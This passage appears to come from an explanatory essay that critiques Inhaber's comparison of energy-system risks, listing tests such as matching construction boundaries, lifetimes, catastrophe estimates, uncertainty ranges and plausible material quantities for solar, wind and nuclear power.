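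- **Same chain limits.** The Lemberg letter found that renewable systems were less risky than conventional ones if both construction and backup were left out. But solar panels burn no fuel, so construction causes most of their harm, and leaving it out favours them however dangerous they are to build. A fair comparison includes construction for both technologies.

- **Same period.** Inhaber assumed that wind turbines and solar heating would last 20 years and most other systems 30. Giving them 30 years as well would spread the harm from construction over half as much energy again, cutting it by a third per unit. Our World in Data's rates have a different mismatch, because the solar and nuclear deaths come from different years.

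- **Same treatment of unseen events.** Inhaber used models such as Rasmussen's to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophes, but relied on past accidents for every other technology. Solar had almost no past, so its estimated risk of catastrophe was zero by default. *Is solar riskier than nuclear*, another of his articles, concluded from historical statistics that catastrophes were a very small part of nuclear risk. That was before Chernobyl. If Chernobyl killed 16,000 people, nuclear accidents have cost about 10 days per megawatt-year, as much as his total for nuclear power from all causes.

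- **Stated uncertainty.** Inhaber's table gives only the upper ends of his ranges. The Department of Energy estimated that air pollution from coal plants kills between 4.6 and 75 people per 1,000 megawatt-years. If coal supplies a quarter of a solar system's output, that range alone can change solar's total by about 106 days per megawatt-year, ten times nuclear's total.

- **Plausible physical quantities.** A 2.5-megawatt wind turbine that averages 37% of its maximum output produces about 28 megawatt-years in 30 years. At Inhaber's 760 tonnes per megawatt-year, it would need 21,000 tonnes of materials, nearly three times the weight of the iron in the Eiffel Tower. The American design needed about 275 tonnes.

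- **The assumption that reverses the ranking.** Removing backup still leaves solar 24 times as dangerous as nuclear power, so backup alone doesn't decide the order. To reverse it, the remaining estimate for solar, mostly materials and labour, would have to be more than 24 times too high. Caputo's total implies that it was about 34 times too high. Someone with time to check only one part of the report should therefore start with the materials and labour.
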